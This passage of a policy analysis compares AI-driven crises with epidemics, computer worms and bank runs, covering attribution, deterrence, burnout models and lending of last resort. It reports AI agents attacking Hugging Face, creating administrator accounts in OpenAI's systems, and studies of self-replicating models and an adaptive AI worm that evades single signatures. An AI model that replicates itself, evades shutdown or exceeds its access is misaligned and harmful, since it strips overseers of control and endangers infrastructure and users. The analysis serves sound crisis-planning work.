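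Participants' preferred response depended on whom they suspected. If China had done it, they regarded the attack as an act of war and wanted to respond assertively to forestall Chinese moves in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists had done it, they wanted a broad international coalition, preferably including China. A rogue AI would call for rapid cooperation with China to lock down networks. A government can hardly mobilise against China while asking for its help, so a wrong guess could rule out the response that was needed.

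Participants therefore looked for steps that made sense whoever was responsible. They suggested strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating possibly compromised data centres, and planning how to neutralise dangerous robots and vehicles. In the second turn, every group wanted to attack the rogue AI, but none was sure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating one infected data centre to using electromagnetic-pulse weapons, which disable electronics over a wide area. Many thought an effective response might be nearly impossible by then because the agents had spread so far.

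The exercise is evidence of what people would want to know and do, but it did not test whether any response would work. RAND withheld the culprit's identity in the first turn, so attribution was bound to become a major theme. According to the report, 33 of the 50 participants were analysts from RAND and elsewhere, and one of the four groups included only one current or former official. Still, the central finding doesn't depend much on who took part, because a real government would have to choose between confronting China and working with it.

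Attribution matters less for stopping an attack than for responding to the attacker. Hutchins stopped WannaCry without knowing who had made it, and the US government publicly blamed North Korea only in December 2017. A victim can also stop an attack by AI agents without knowing who runs them if it can shut them out, as Hugging Face did. But switching the agents off is up to whoever runs them, so identifying the operator can be part of containing them.

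### Deterrence without a human principal

Threats, sanctions and negotiations normally target an agent's principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf it acts. It is unclear what these measures could achieve against AI agents that nobody directs.

Deterrence by punishment works only if the attacker values something the defender can take away, believes the threat, and expects to keep what it values by holding back. Even against people, it may not work. Chuck Freilich, a former Israeli deputy national security adviser, has argued that stateless groups seeking nuclear weapons are hard to deter because they have no "address" to retaliate against. A commentary from the Macdonald-Laurier Institute, a Canadian think tank, disputes this. Stateless groups at least have members, money and often sponsors, all of which governments can threaten.

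An AI agent may have nothing comparable to lose. Deletion is a weak threat to a program whose run will end in an hour, and some of the agents at Hugging Face gave up their own chance of passing to help the others. An agent might also not believe the threat is real if it thinks it is being tested, a possibility AISI could not rule out. A more capable system with aims that extended well beyond one run might have a good deal to lose. Those aims would make it more dangerous than today's agents, but possibly also easier to threaten.

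Sanctions have a similar difficulty. An agent that needs to rent computers or pay for services depends on accounts that banks and cloud companies can close. Closing them usefully limits what the agent can do, but it doesn't pressure the agent to change its mind, and an agent running on stolen machines may not need the accounts.

Defenders can also try to convince an attacker that the attack will fail, which strategists call deterrence by denial. Brown and Cox suggest that revealing credible information about countermeasures could make attacks less attractive to terrorists. With AI agents this might backfire, as the imagined check did in the Hugging Face attack. AISI also sees good reason to believe that near-impossible tasks push models towards more transgressive solutions. Denial will probably work better if the agent has an acceptable alternative, such as reporting that it cannot do the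 task.

Negotiation requires a way to communicate, something to offer, and some confidence that the other side will keep its word. In RAND's scenario the AI was silent, and participants wanted a psychological analysis of its intentions before deciding how to approach it. An agent that is only trying to finish a task might stop if someone withdrew the task, a much smaller concession than most human attackers demand. But there may be hundreds of copies of the agent, and a bargain with one would not necessarily bind the rest. OpenAI and AISI did not have to negotiate, because each could end the runs once it knew about them.

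In most cases there will still be people to pressure, even if none of them ordered the attack. Courts and regulators can punish the companies that trained the model, run it and own the computers it runs on, as California is trying to do with OpenAI. The prospect of punishment gives companies a reason to take care beforehand and to stop their agents quickly, although fear of liability may also make them slow to admit that the agents are theirs. Once an agent is beyond the reach of all these companies, punishing them cannot stop it, though it can still influence the next developer.

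### Speculators, depositors and hackers

Harms that adapt to the response are not entirely new, since they also appeared in financial and cyber crises. Before 2008, banks moved loans into separate vehicles where capital rules were lighter. Speculators watch how much foreign currency a central bank has left and attack its currency when those reserves look low. Within days of Hutchins's fix for WannaCry, a version with a new web address was circulating.

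Bank depositors adapt to what they expect to happen, which can help the authorities. A depositor who expects others to withdraw their money has reason to withdraw hers first. If she believes a government guarantee, she has no reason to join the run, and the government may not have to pay anything. A guarantee should also work in an AI-driven panic in which false reports frighten people, provided that they hear of it and believe it. If automated programs move the deposits, it will work only if the programs take it into account.

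The objection is largely right about computer attackers, the closest comparison. Con artists and hackers have long used false identities, anonymity networks and malicious code contributions, and AISI itself says standard cyber hygiene is still the most effective response. AI agents differ from human attackers mostly in degree. They can make more attempts at lower cost, and copies can continue one another's work. The lack of a principal is closer to a difference in kind, but it weakens only the lessons about deterrence and bargaining, and only when no company can stop the agent.

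AI agents differ in kind from passive hazards. A ministry can publish every threshold in its pandemic plan because a virus cannot read it. A plan for stopping rogue agents, however, should not reveal exactly what sets off the alarm, since an agent with internet access may find it. Security agencies have long kept such details secret from human adversaries, so planners can avoid much of this problem by borrowing from counterterrorism and cyberdefence instead of public health.

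A difference of degree can still make a defence borrowed from another field the wrong choice. In the two-site example, suppose the adversary has some chance q of finding out where the guards are before it strikes. Random protection then loses about 44(1 + q) on average, while always guarding A loses 80, so random protection is better as long as q is below 80%. A burglar who has to drive past the building may rarely reach 80%, but an AI agent that can test both sites all night with little effort might exceed it, and always guarding A would then be the better defence.

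## Whether AI-driven harms burn out

A harmful process burns out when it uses up what it needs to continue. An epidemic, for example, can end without anyone stopping it because it runs out of people to infect. Many emergency plans depend on burnout. Hospitals cancel routine operations and governments close schools, expecting to return to normal once the wave has passed. The WannaCry ransomware, by contrast, stopped because Marcus Hutchins disabled it, not because it burned out.

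If a harm does not burn out and nobody stops it, temporary measures may only postpone it. So it matters whether AI-driven harms use up something they need to continue, and how quickly it is replaced.

### How an epidemic runs out of people

The usual way to study burnout is the SIR model, which epidemiologists developed in the 1920s. It divides a population into three groups. Susceptible people can catch the disease, infected people have it and can pass it on, and recovered people are immune. If s, i and r are the shares of the population in each group, then

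ds/dt = −βsi

di/dt = βsi − gi

dr/dt = gi

Here β is the contact rate, as in the equation for Code-Red, and g is the recovery rate. If g is 1 per day, an infection lasts one day on average. The basic reproduction number, R0 = β/g, is the number of people one infected person infects when everyone else is susceptible.

Suppose R0 is 3. When only a third of the population is still susceptible, each infected person infects one other, and the number of infected people stops rising. By then, two thirds of the population is no longer susceptible. This share is the herd-immunity threshold, and it equals 1 − 1/R0.

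The epidemic continues past the threshold because about 30% of the population is infected at that moment, and those people go on infecting others, though fewer than one each. Dividing the first equation by the third gives ds/dr = −R0s, so s = e^(−R0r) if the outbreak began with a few cases. At the end nobody is infected, so s = 1 − r. The share z that has caught the disease by then therefore satisfies

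1 − z = e^(−3z)

which gives z ≈ 94%. Burnout without any intervention is a very expensive way to end an epidemic, since it infects 27% of the population beyond the two thirds needed for herd immunity.

Temporary restrictions can permanently prevent those extra infections. If restrictions slow the disease enough that few people are infected when the population reaches the threshold, the government can lift them and the disease will dwindle. This would spare up to 27% of the population, provided that people who have recovered stay immune.

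### Worms and forced sales

A worm that picks internet addresses at random slows down for a similar reason. As it spreads, more of the vulnerable machines it finds are already infected. Stuart Staniford, a security researcher, fitted a model of this pattern to Code-Red's two outbreaks in the summer of 2001. *CRv2 August 1st dynamics* (Staniford, 2001) estimates that each infected machine at first infected about 1.8 others an hour in July. When the worm became active again on 1 August, the rate was about 0.7, and by that evening the worm had "pretty much saturated". The initial rate is proportional to the number of vulnerable machines, so Staniford inferred that there were a little less than half as many as in July. At these rates, the model implies that the worm took about two and a half hours to go from 10% to 90% of vulnerable machines infected in July, and over six hours in August.

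Slowing a scanning worm does not by itself reduce the number of machines it eventually reaches. *Limiting Self-Propagating Malware Based on Connection Failure Behavior through Hyper-Compact Estimators* (2016) derives that the time to infect any given share of vulnerable machines is inversely proportional to the worm's scanning rate. Halving the rate doubles the time, which is useful if administrators use the extra time to patch.

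Saturation also differs from burnout. In the simple worm model, machines never recover, so once the worm has run out of new targets, every vulnerable machine is infected and stays infected. A worm that encrypts files once has done most of its damage by then, but one that steals passwords or sends spam keeps doing harm until somebody cleans the machines.

Forced selling in a financial panic can burn out as well. Investors who have borrowed to buy assets may have to sell when prices fall, and their sales push prices down further. Suppose each dollar of forced sales leads to another k dollars. If k is 0.6, an initial $10 billion of sales grows to 10/(1 − 0.6) = $25 billion and then stops. If k is above 1, each round is bigger than the last, until the borrowers have little left to sell or prices are low enough to attract buyers using their own money. The same limits apply to funds that AI programs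 manage, although programs that sell short can keep going for longer. Like an epidemic, a panic may do enormous damage before it ends this way.

### When immunity does not last

A patched computer resembles a recovered patient, but only until someone finds another flaw in its software. To include this, let recovered machines become susceptible again at a rate w. The equations become

ds/dt = −βsi + wr

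di/dt = βsi − gi

dr/dt = gi − wr

If R0 is above 1 and w above zero, the infection settles at a constant level. For the infected share to stay constant, s must equal 1/R0, and for the recovered share to stay constant, gi must equal wr. Since the three shares add up to 1, the infected share is

i = (1 − 1/R0) × w/(g + w)

The table gives the results for R0 = 3 and g = 1 a day, so a machine stays infected for one day on average.

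| Rate w at which machines lose immunity | Average time immune | Steady share infected | Average time between infections of one machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | permanent | 0 | no reinfection |
| 0.01 a day | 100 days | about 0.7% | about 150 days |
| 0.1 a day | 10 days | about 6% | about 16 days |
| 1 a day | 1 day | about 33% | 3 days |

Even at the 6% infected share in the third row, the average machine is infected about twice a month, indefinitely. If staff clean machines without fixing the flaw at all, the machines immediately become susceptible again, and the infected share rises to 67%. OpenAI's short-lived repair of early July 2026 was somewhere between these cases.

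Temporary restrictions work much less well here than in the SIR model. They reduce infections while they last, but the steady level depends only on R0, g and w, so infections return to that level after the restrictions end. Lowering that level for good requires a lasting change in at least one of these parameters. If responders cleaned machines twice as fast, R0 would fall to 1.5 and the infected share would fall from 6% to about 1.6%. If they cleaned machines more than three times as fast, R0 would fall below 1 and the infection would die out.

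This model leaves out a good deal:

- Machines do not mix at random. Firewalls separate them, and some are much easier to attack than others.
- Chance matters when few machines are infected. Epidemiologists studying measles found that a disease needs a population of a certain size to persist, and that in smaller ones it tends to die out between waves. A company might similarly rid its own network of a worm that persists on the internet.
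- Immunity may disappear suddenly. One new flaw in a popular program can expose millions of machines on the same day, which would produce waves instead of a steady level.
- The rates are fixed, although both sides can change them. An attacker who searches for new flaws raises w, and a defender who finds and patches them first lowers it.

The 6% is not a forecast for any real worm, but the difference between w = 0 and w > 0 would remain in a more realistic model. AI could plausibly raise w by making flaws easier to find and use.

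### What an AI-driven harm could use up

At least four things could run out:

- Vulnerable targets. These may be machines with a certain flaw or people who would fall for a certain trick. They run out if targets become immune faster than new ones appear.
- Computing power. An AI agent stops when its computer does. The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on OpenAI's machines and had limited budgets, so each run would have ended eventually.
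- Money. An agent that rents servers has to pay for them, and so does a criminal who runs one.
- The operator's interest. People give up on attacks that don't pay, or get what they wanted and stop.

An outage at a model provider lasts until the provider fixes the fault. It does not burn out, because it does not need new victims to continue. Whether an engineered pathogen burned out would depend, as with any other pathogen, on how long immunity lasted and whether the pathogen mutated.

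Fraud is limited mainly by money and interest. An attempt is worth making if the chance of success multiplied by the takings is more than the attempt costs. Suppose a successful scam call brings in $1,000. If a human caller costs $5 per attempt, one call in 200 has to succeed to break even. If an AI voice costs five cents, one in 20,000 is enough. These figures are invented, but the cost of an attempt has probably fallen. Cheaper calls make it worthwhile to try people who are hard to fool, so the pool of targets grows even though people are no easier to fool than before.

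People also lose their immunity to fraud. Someone who has learned to distrust a call from "the bank" may still believe one that seems to come from her daughter, and young people open their first bank accounts every year. There is little reason to expect AI-assisted fraud to run out of victims. Steady fraud is too gradual to count as an AI shock, but a sudden surge could be one, perhaps after a new method defeats many banks' identity checks at once. Once banks fixed the checks, fraud would probably fall to some ordinary level and stay there. Police and banks can still act against the people running the fraud, who need somewhere to receive the money.

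A self-spreading agent is different because it may not need anyone to stay interested, or even money if it runs on stolen machines. It would still need targets and computing power, but each suitable machine it captured would add computing power. In 2024, METR described this danger as rogue replication, in which agents acquire resources and evade shutdown without human control. It found no decisive barrier to agents doing this on a large scale, and suggested that they could support themselves through fraud. METR was considering what sufficiently capable agents might do, and experiments have since tested parts of its analysis.

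### Evidence on self-replication

The longest series of results comes from RepliBench, AISI's tests of the skills an AI system would need to copy itself across the internet, such as passing a financial service's identity checks and buying computing power. According to AISI's December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 of these tests. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. The models were best at the early stages, obtaining money and computing power, and struggled to install themselves on new machines and keep their access. AISI thought they were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, where an agent has to complete all the steps in sequence without being noticed.

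*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, Palisade Research, May 2026) reports experiments in which researchers told models to break into a server and then install a working copy of a model there. Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model small enough to run on a single data-centre GPU (the type of chip that runs most AI models), copied itself in 16 of the 48 runs in which it did not refuse. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% of such runs and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in 33%. Both were installing a Qwen model because they had no access to their own weights. Claude Opus 4, released nine months before Opus 4.6, succeeded in 6%.

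Air and colleagues also showed that a copy could make another copy. They started Qwen3.6-27B on a server in Canada with one prompt. It copied itself to a machine in the United States. That copy made another in Finland, which made a third in India. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes. Each server had a different kind of flaw, and nobody intervened until the researchers stopped the experiment.

The researchers had made this fairly easy. Each server had one simple flaw, no defences, a suitable GPU and a password stored where the agent could get at it, and the agent knew which server to attack. On the real internet, an agent would first have to find such machines, which Air and colleagues think is probably the main obstacle. A larger Qwen model's rate of producing a working copy also fell along the chain, from 19% at the first step to 9% at the second and 6% at the third, though the targets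 differed too. But an agent with a low success rate can still spread if it can keep trying.

Another experiment, published in June 2026, ran an AI-driven worm long enough that it could run short of targets. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) released the worm 15 times, for seven days each, on an isolated network of 33 machines they had built. Unlike WannaCry, which had a fixed way of breaking in, this worm used a small open-weight model to work out a separate attack for each machine. On average, it gained elevated access to about 23 machines and copied itself to about 20, or 62% of the network. In some runs it reached a seventh generation of copies.

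The worm grew at a steady rate at first, then slowed as it approached the size of the network and only the harder machines were left. Older worms saturated in a similar way, which suggests that an adaptive attacker can also run short of targets. But only 44% of the worm's attempts to exploit a machine succeeded, and copies kept retrying machines that earlier copies had failed to exploit, so a single failed attack is weak evidence that a machine is safe.

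The experiment cannot show whether such a worm would burn out, because nobody cleaned or patched any machines during the seven days. It offers some evidence about w, however. Three machines had flaws that became public in April and May 2026, after the model's training ended. When given published information about these flaws, the worm gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts. A machine that was safe in March could have become a target in May without any change to the model. How often this would happen outside the laboratory depends on whether owners patch their machines before the worm arrives.

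Guan and colleagues gave every machine at least one flaw, provided tools for copying the worm's files, and installed no antivirus, firewall or other detection software. Most real networks would have fewer flaws and some monitoring, so the 62% is closer to an upper limit for this worm than to an estimate of what it would do to a company. A worm with a stronger model might do better.

None of this shows much about whether an AI system would spread without being told to. Air and colleagues note that AISI has reported no spontaneous attempts in its tests. They also cite a 2025 study by Boxuan Zhang and others in which more than half of the models tested tried to replicate when they were under operational pressure and had access to a cluster of machines. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) sets up a related test, in which an automated process periodically shuts down services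 to reclaim resources. Such pressure matters for containment because defenders create something similar when they remove copies one by one. Whether an agent would spread unprompted matters little when people are behind the attack, since they can tell it to spread.

### Finding AI systems on dispersed hardware

If a self-spreading agent does not run out of targets, someone has to find its copies and shut them down. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, describe how the difficulty depends on where the copies are. If they are in a few data centres, investigators can locate the data centres from internet addresses or other traces and turn them off. If many copies are on home computers or on a botnet, a network of machines that an attacker controls without their owners' knowledge, finding them all might be "effectively impossible",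 and the remaining options would be drastic ones such as cutting off electricity.

A running model leaves traces. Air and colleagues mention large file transfers, unusual GPU use, new model-serving programs and network scanning. But these are routine at companies that work with AI. Air and colleagues' agents also copied the files in several different ways and configured each new copy differently, so defenders could not rely on one signature, as they could with Code-Red. Each replication took 30 to 60 minutes, whereas the security firm Mandiant put the median time that organisations take to detect an intruder at 10 days.

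If every copy made another each hour, one copy would become more than a million within a day. So the number of suitable machines would probably limit the outbreak long before detection did. Finding copies late would still matter, because machines would stay infected until then and could attack again whenever new targets appeared.

An agent might avoid copying itself. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how investigators could use public information to detect a loss of control, points out that an agent could instead pay to use models through commercial providers, under a false name if necessary. It would then need no stolen weights and no GPUs of its own. Investigators would have to look for odd patterns of use and unexplained bills, which the providers can see and outsiders mostly can't. The study describes traces of infrastructure as the most promising way to detect such agents, for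 those with the right data. This arrangement also helps defenders, because a provider that recognises the agent can close its account.

Governments and companies can also reduce the resources available to the agent without knowing where each copy is, which may be more practical than searching for them all once the agent has spread widely. Barnett and colleagues suggest stricter identity checks at cloud companies, financial services and online job platforms, searches for software flaws ahead of time, and publicity campaigns asking people not to cooperate with rogue AI. In the model, fixing flaws removes susceptible machines, and identity checks make it harder for an agent to replace the machines it loses.

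### Endemic diseases, old worms and scarce hardware

Not all past crises burned out, so persistence alone would not set AI-driven harms apart. Many diseases become endemic, which means that they persist at some level because immunity fades, the pathogen changes or children are born without immunity. The model with reinfection is a standard model of such diseases. The WHO ended its international emergency for COVID-19, for example, in May 2023 while the virus was still circulating, since by then most people had some protection against severe illness. An emergency can end while the harm persists, provided the harm has become bearable.

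Computer worms have also outlived their first outbreaks. Code-Red came back in the months after July 2001, partly because infected machines with wrong clocks restarted it. A rival worm, Code Red 2, had displaced it for a time, but Code-Red returned when Code Red 2 shut down as programmed. Conficker, a worm from 2008, was still on hundreds of thousands of machines years later. Some of the flaws that worms exploit persist too. Guan and colleagues chose flaws for their 2026 network from catalogues of those that attackers use, and included the one that WannaCry had exploited nine years earlier.

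These examples suggest that AI-driven harms differ from earlier ones much less than supposed. Planners were already wrong to expect COVID-19 or a worm to vanish after one wave, and living with endemic disease is a better guide to persistent AI-driven harms than a single wave is. But the way COVID-19 became bearable may not carry over. People who catch it again are usually less ill than they would have been without any immunity. A company that has cleaned up after one intrusion has no such built-in protection against the next, which may do more damage. It has to pay for its resilience, through backups and better separation between systems.

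Scarce hardware is a stronger reason to expect limits on self-spreading agents. Air and colleagues acknowledge that few servers on the internet have a GPU with enough memory for a capable model. A leading commercial model would be even harder to spread, because it would have to get its weights out of its developer's systems and might then need specialised equipment to run. For now, the systems that can copy themselves most easily are much weaker than the best ones.

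But this limit is loosening as small models improve. Qwen3.6-27B runs on a GPU that costs one or two dollars an hour to rent, and it matched GPT-5.4 in the Palisade tests. An infected machine may also manage without a GPU. In the design that Guan and colleagues studied, ordinary computers and even small connected devices carried the worm and sent their questions to a model on one of the infected GPU machines. Only five of the 33 machines in the test network were designated as having GPUs. (In the main runs the researchers simulated this arrangement with a shared pool of GPUs outside the network. In a separate test with real ones, the worm set up a new copy of its model in 69% of 32 attempts.)

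The infected computers without GPUs can't plan further attacks unless they can reach a model, so responders could start by isolating the few machines that run one. They would need to isolate all of them, because the worm's copies can switch from one GPU machine to another. That would stop the worm at least until it found a new GPU machine or a commercial provider.

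## The missing lender of last resort

Central banks respond to a financial panic by lending until it stops, as they did in 2008. A lender of last resort is an institution, usually a central bank, that lends to solvent but illiquid banks when nobody else will. These banks own more than they owe, but they can't turn what they own into cash fast enough to pay the people who want their money immediately.

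An AI shock may also leave sound organisations short of something they urgently need. If nobody can supply as much of it as they require, then lending of last resort, the most effective tool of the 2008 rescue, has no equivalent.

### Bagehot's rule

The English banker Henry Thornton worked out most of the theory of the lender of last resort in 1802, and the journalist Walter Bagehot made it famous in 1873. Bagehot was responding to the panic of 1866, which followed the collapse of Overend & Gurney, London's biggest dealer in short-term commercial debt. As the Reserve Bank of Australia's *Bagehot and the Lender of Last Resort* recounts, the Bank of England refused to support the firm, then contained the panic by lending to the financial system. Bagehot's rule is that in a panic the central bank should lend early and freely to solvent firms, against good collateral and at a high interest rate.

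Humphrey's *Lender of Last Resort* explains the reason for each part of Bagehot's rule. Lending freely convinces people that cash will not run out. The central bank should value collateral as it would in ordinary times, because even sound assets sell for too little in a panic. The high rate makes banks try every other lender first and repay quickly afterwards. Insolvent banks should fail, since a bank that expects a rescue has less reason to be careful. Bagehot also wanted the central bank to announce all this in advance, so that people would know it would lend in a panic.

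### Why a solvent bank can fail

Suppose a bank owes its depositors 100. It holds 20 in cash and loans that will repay 90, so it is solvent, with 10 to spare. But the loans would fetch only 40 if the bank sold them today. If all the depositors demand their money at once, the bank can pay only 60, and it fails.

A much smaller run would also ruin it. Let w be the amount that depositors withdraw. Once the cash has gone, the bank has to sell loans, and each 1 that it raises costs it 90/40 = 2.25 in later repayments. It can still pay the remaining depositors in full if

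90 − 2.25(w − 20) ≥ 100 − w

which gives w ≤ 28. A depositor who doesn't need her money yet should leave it in the bank if she expects withdrawals to stay below 28. If she expects them to go higher, she should join the queue, and so should everyone who thinks as she does.

The central idea of *Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity* (Diamond and Dybvig, 1983) is that the same bank can operate normally or suffer a run, depending on which its depositors expect. Almost anything that changes their expectations can therefore start a run. *Banks and Liquidity Creation* (Diamond, 2007) gives the example of a newspaper story about a bank's poor performance. Depositors who know the story is wrong may still withdraw their money because they expect others to believe it. A convincing AI-generated fake could have the same effect.

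Now suppose the central bank lends 80 against the loans. The bank has 100 and can pay everyone. When the borrowers repay 90, the central bank gets back its 80 plus up to 10 (12.5%) in interest. It may not have to lend anything, because its promise to lend can stop a run as a government guarantee does. If the depositors who really need cash withdraw less than 20, the bank can pay them itself. Diamond and Dybvig prove a result of this kind for deposit insurance, which is a government guarantee, and argue that a lender of last resort can provide a similar service.

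If the loans are really worth 40, the bank owns 60 and owes 100. If the central bank lent it 80, the bank could still pay its depositors but could repay only 40. The lending would shift the loss from the depositors to the central bank and leave the bank insolvent. On the day of the run, the sound bank and the unsound one look alike because either bank's loans would sell for 40.

Rescuing a sound bank depends on three conditions: the bank's problem is a lack of money, the lender can create money at once, and somebody can judge whether the bank is solvent. Humphrey calls sole control over an inexhaustible supply of money the first requisite of a lender of last resort. A private insurer lacks that control, so it has to hold reserves to make its promises believable, while governments can tax or create money instead. Judging solvency has always been the weakest condition, and Thornton thought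 it would often be very difficult to give neither too much help nor too little.

A lender of last resort can end a bank run with a promise to lend only because fear causes the run. A data centre that has lost its cooling stays offline whatever its customers expect, so a similar promise would not restore service.

### What runs short in an AI shock

Money is the main shortage in only one of the four kinds of AI shock.

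| Kind of AI shock | What runs short | Can anyone issue it at once? |
|---|---|---|
| Failure of a widely used model or provider | Computing capacity, or a version of the model that customers can trust | Capacity, no. An earlier version, yes, if it is sound and there are machines to run it |
| AI-assisted attack by people | Clean machines and skilled responders, or vaccines and hospital staff after a biological attack | No |
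| Unauthorised action by AI agents | Clean machines, skilled responders, trustworthy passwords and keys | Passwords and keys, yes, once the system that issues them is secure. The rest, no |
| AI-driven financial panic | Money, and confidence that others won't run | Yes, a central bank can |

Trusted software is the closest equivalent to money because copying it costs almost nothing. A provider that has released a faulty update may be able to give every customer the previous version within minutes. But somebody often has to install the copy. The Windows patch was available to NHS trusts two months before WannaCry, but it could not protect machines on which nobody had installed it.

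New passwords and access keys are also easy to issue, but they help only if the intruder can't issue its own. If an intruder can create its own administrator accounts, as the agents inside OpenAI's systems did, new keys may be no safer than the old ones until the owner has shut it out.

Skilled responders take years to train. Chatham House recommends rapid-response teams that allied countries could share, probably through the network of AI safety institutes. Sharing would get experts to where they are most useful, but if several countries needed the same people at once, some would have to wait. AI could do part of the responders' work if they still had a system they trusted.

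Confidence is harder to restore after a technical failure than after a bank run. Depositors believe a central bank because it can pay them all. A government's announcement that an AI service is safe again is only as credible as the checks behind it, and those checks take time.

### Reserves, mutual aid and insurance

One substitute for a lender is reserve computing capacity, which a government or the providers themselves could pay for in advance. A central bank can lend to two banks almost as easily as to one, but covering a second failed provider takes much more reserve capacity. Suppose five providers each serve 20 units of demand and have capacity for 25. If one fails, the other four have 20 units to spare, exactly enough for its customers. If two fail, the other three have only 15 units to spare for 40 units of demand. To meet it all, each provider would need capacity for more than 33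 units, or two thirds more than it normally uses.

Two providers could well fail together, because they may share a cloud company, a type of chip or a piece of software. Engineers call it a common-mode failure when one cause brings down several supposedly independent systems. A reserve that depends on the same company, chip or software fails with them.

The Bank of England in Bagehot's time had a similar problem. It could print notes but not gold, and because people could exchange the notes for gold, it had to keep a gold reserve. As Humphrey recounts, Bagehot thought a panic was certain if the reserve fell below the "apprehension minimum". Spare computing capacity is more like the gold than the notes, because someone has to acquire it beforehand, it can run out, and customers who see it running low have a reason to take more than they need.

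Providers could make the reserve cheaper by using it for work they can interrupt in an emergency, such as training new models. They would also need a rule for allocating the reserve. Bagehot relied on a high price to direct scarce cash to its most valuable uses, but in an auction for computing capacity a trading firm could outbid a hospital. A priority list that governments and providers had agreed on in advance would be safer.

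Mutual aid would use the spare capacity that competitors already have. Seers (2026) reports that the Bank of England is considering whether banks need "enhanced recovery", in which one bank takes over another's basic functions during a disruption. AI providers could similarly agree to serve a failed rival's customers. Those customers would also have to prepare, because a program tested with one model may behave differently with another.

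Even providers willing to help each other may hold back in an emergency. Thornton observed that a prudent commercial banker lends less in a panic to protect his own bank, while the central bank has to lend more. A provider whose rival has just suffered an intrusion has similar reasons to save its capacity for its own customers and refuse the rival's files. An agreement would have to bind providers before the emergency, perhaps with penalties for backing out.

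Mutual aid between banks could also fail if the banks rely on the same model, because a model failure may leave the bank offering help no better off than the one that needs it. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a set of lecture slides on financial systems, Danielsson (2026) expects most private and public institutions to end up running the same few models, since only a handful of companies operate at the frontier.

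The third substitute, a government insurance backstop, would compensate victims of an outage but not shorten it. The money would help some of them a great deal. A software firm whose product depends on a failed model loses its income but still has to pay wages and rent, so it could go bankrupt even though its business is sound. Diamond and Dybvig's argument for public insurance applies because a provider's customers would all claim at once and might exhaust a private insurer's reserves.

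A backstop could also make a large outage more likely. Diamond and Dybvig point out that if governments rescue banks only when many fail together, banks have an incentive to take the same risks. Companies that buy AI services might likewise choose the most popular provider, expecting help if an outage hits all its customers at once. An insurer could weaken this incentive by covering only customers with a tested backup.

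### A backstop or a bailout

A liquidity backstop is temporary support for something sound, and the lender expects its money back. A bailout covers a loss. In the example, the loan of 80 to the sound bank is a backstop, while the same loan to the unsound bank includes a bailout of 40.

Generous lending doesn't have to turn into bailouts. Bignon, Flandreau and Ugolini found that the Bank of England's exposure to default fell as its role as lender of last resort grew in the mid-nineteenth century. The Bank lent freely but required good collateral.

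The distinction also applies to support in kind. If a fire closes a provider's data centre but leaves its model intact, lending the provider machines for a week is a backstop, and the provider can pay for them. But if the model itself has started to evade its operators' controls, lending more machines would keep an unsound system running and might increase the harm.

Officials would find it hard to tell which case they faced. Bank examiners make mistakes, but they have long experience of valuing loans, and nobody has comparable experience of certifying an AI system during an emergency. Chatham House notes that private companies control most of the information about how AI systems behave and fail. Even the company may be wrong, as OpenAI was in July 2026 when it thought it had shut down every version of its research model. Perhaps the closest equivalent to good collateral is an older version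 of the model with a long record of safe use, stored where the fault could not have reached it.

A provider may also be short of money because its business has failed. A government might reasonably pay to keep the provider's servers running while hospitals move to another supplier. That would bail out the service but need not rescue the shareholders. Diamond and Dybvig note that deposit insurance can protect depositors while leaving a failed bank's owners and managers to bear their losses.

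### When the shock is a financial panic

An AI-driven run is still a shortage of money, so the lender of last resort keeps its main advantage, but it has less time to act. *Artificial intelligence and financial crises* (Danielsson and Uthemann, 2024) uses game theory to argue that AI makes crises faster and more severe. AI systems process information well and draw on much of the same data, and in a crisis each gains by doing what it expects the others to do. In the bank example, a program that manages deposits would try to pull them out before withdrawals passed 28. If many programs read the same signals, they might all do so within minutes.

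Danielsson and Uthemann propose that central banks commit in advance to emergency lending that starts automatically. This would be faster and could also prevent some runs. When lending is at officials' discretion, depositors can run because they doubt that the officials will lend. Diamond and Dybvig cite the 1930s, when the Federal Reserve lent too little.

The drawback is that no official checks whether the bank is solvent. If the rule is to lend up to 80 against the loans, the central bank saves the sound bank but loses 40 on the unsound one. Under a more cautious rule, it might lend only 40, which it could recover in either case. The sound bank could then borrow against its loans instead of selling them cheaply, so, ignoring interest, it could survive withdrawals of up to 60 rather than 28. It would still fail if everyone withdrew their money. To lend more without taking large losses,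 the central bank would have to value the loans before the crisis and keep its valuations up to date.

Officials have so far concentrated on other parts of the problem. The Bank of England is running simulations to see whether AI agents might sell together and deepen a market fall, according to Reuters' *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026). In the speech *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026), one of the Bank's deputy governors, urged central banks to adapt fast and strengthen resilience, and said the Bank was considering ways to halt trading across a whole market. In June the Financial Stability Board (2026) proposed 12 practices for financial firms that adopt AI, covering matters such as board oversight and the choice of models. Orrick's *Financial Stability Board publishes report on ‘sound’ AI practices for financial institutions* (2026) notes that these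 practices were not meant to address the risks of frontier models.

The Board's chair, Andrew Bailey, did address those risks in an August letter to G20 finance ministers and central bankers. The Financial Stability Board's *FSB Chair warns of risks arising from frontier Artificial Intelligence (AI) models* (2026) reports that he asked financial institutions to make sure they can recover from attacks and that their critical suppliers are resilient. Chatham House suggests that the Board's arrangements for coordinating authorities in a crisis should also cover AI-enabled financial shocks. That could help central banks agree on what is happening, but the Board has no money of its own to lend.

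Some AI-driven financial shocks would also resemble the bank whose loans are worth 40. AJ Bell's *Rapid AI advances raising financial stability risks* reports the Bank of England's July 2026 warning that a fall in AI shares could lead to a sharp correction in stock markets. Central bank lending can keep indebted investors from having to dump sound assets, but it can't make an overvalued AI company worth its old price.

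Lending would also not be enough if a cyberattack had destroyed a bank's records or cut it off from the payment system. The bank might have plenty of money but be unable to work out whom it owed or to send the payments. It would need a clean copy of its records and working computers before a loan could do much good.

### Crises that never had such a lender

The lack of a lender of last resort distinguishes an AI shock from a financial crisis, but not from a pandemic or cyberattack. No institution could supply trained nurses on demand in 2020 or clean hospital computers in 2017 the way a central bank can supply money, so the lessons from COVID-19 and WannaCry cannot depend on having one.

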